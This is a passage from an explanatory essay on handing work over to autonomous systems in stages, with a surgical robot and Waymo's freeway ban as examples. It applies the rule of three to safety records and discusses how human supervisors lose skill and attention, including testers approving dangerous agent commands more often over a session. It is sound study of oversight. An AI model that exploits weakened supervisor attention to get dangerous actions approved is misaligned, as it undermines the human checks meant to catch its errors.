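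Starting small limits that danger. After 10,000 operations without a failure, the rule of three puts the risk at 0.03% per operation or less. The combined risk is then at most 3% over the next 100 operations, but could be as high as 95% over the next 10,000. A hospital should therefore expand in steps that are small compared with the record it already has. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this approach by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of completing it without a failure.

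For the surgical robot, the stages might look like this:

| What the robot may do | Condition for more freedom | Condition for less freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Propose steps while a surgeon operates | No dangerous proposal in 3,000 operations | None, since the surgeon has full control |
| Carry out steps that a surgeon approves | No dangerous step in 3,000 more operations, counting those the surgeon stops | One dangerous step |
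| Carry out reversible steps alone and ask before others | In 300 staged emergencies, it always asks and help always arrives in time | One missed request or late answer |
| Complete certain kinds of operation alone, with a surgeon on call | New kinds of operation start from the top row | A near miss, a software change or an unfamiliar kind of patient |

These numbers are only illustrations. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean operations give a bound of 0.1%, and 300 staged emergencies give a bound of 1%. The hospital should set the conditions before it sees the results, because it will be tempted to explain away a failure once it has paid for the robot. For the last condition, someone must also check for unfamiliar patients, since automatic detectors miss many of them.

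Waymo's freeway ban shows how a partial withdrawal can work. The cars kept carrying passengers on surface streets, while freeway testing continued with specialists behind the wheel. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Since the changes made after May did not solve the problem, a regulator could ask Waymo to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1% of the closures it meets. Waymo would need about 300 encounters in which no car entered a closure, all of them after the latest fix and at many different sites.

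Frequent software updates make any such scheme harder to apply. If the manufacturer changes the software monthly and each change sends the robot back a stage, the robot may never complete 3,000 operations with one version. The manufacturer can update less often, or it can show that a change affects only one function and repeat only the tests for that function. Treating every update as harmless, though easier, would mean judging the current software by the record of earlier versions.

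### Supervisors who lose skill or attention

A staged handover depends on the supervisor staying as capable as on the first day. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is unlikely. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled, then leaves them to handle the rare situations that need those skills most.

There is some evidence of this in medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

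A supervisor's attention can fail much sooner than their skill. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. This problem gets worse as the agent improves, because a supervisor who sees one dangerous action in 10,000 has almost no reason to expect the next action to be dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment with approval requests, testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands over the course of a single session.

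A hospital can measure a surgeon's attention by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff inspect. If the surgeon catches all of 50 dangerous steps planted in simulated operations, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The planted errors also give the surgeon practice and a reason to stay alert.

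Surgeons need to perform real operations to maintain their skills. If they stop operating for five years, the hospital can no longer move the robot back a stage, because nobody will be competent to take over. The hospital could reserve some operations for surgeons to perform without the robot. But if the robot has by then become safer than the surgeons, those patients would bear a higher risk to keep a safeguard available for everyone else, and the hospital would need their consent.
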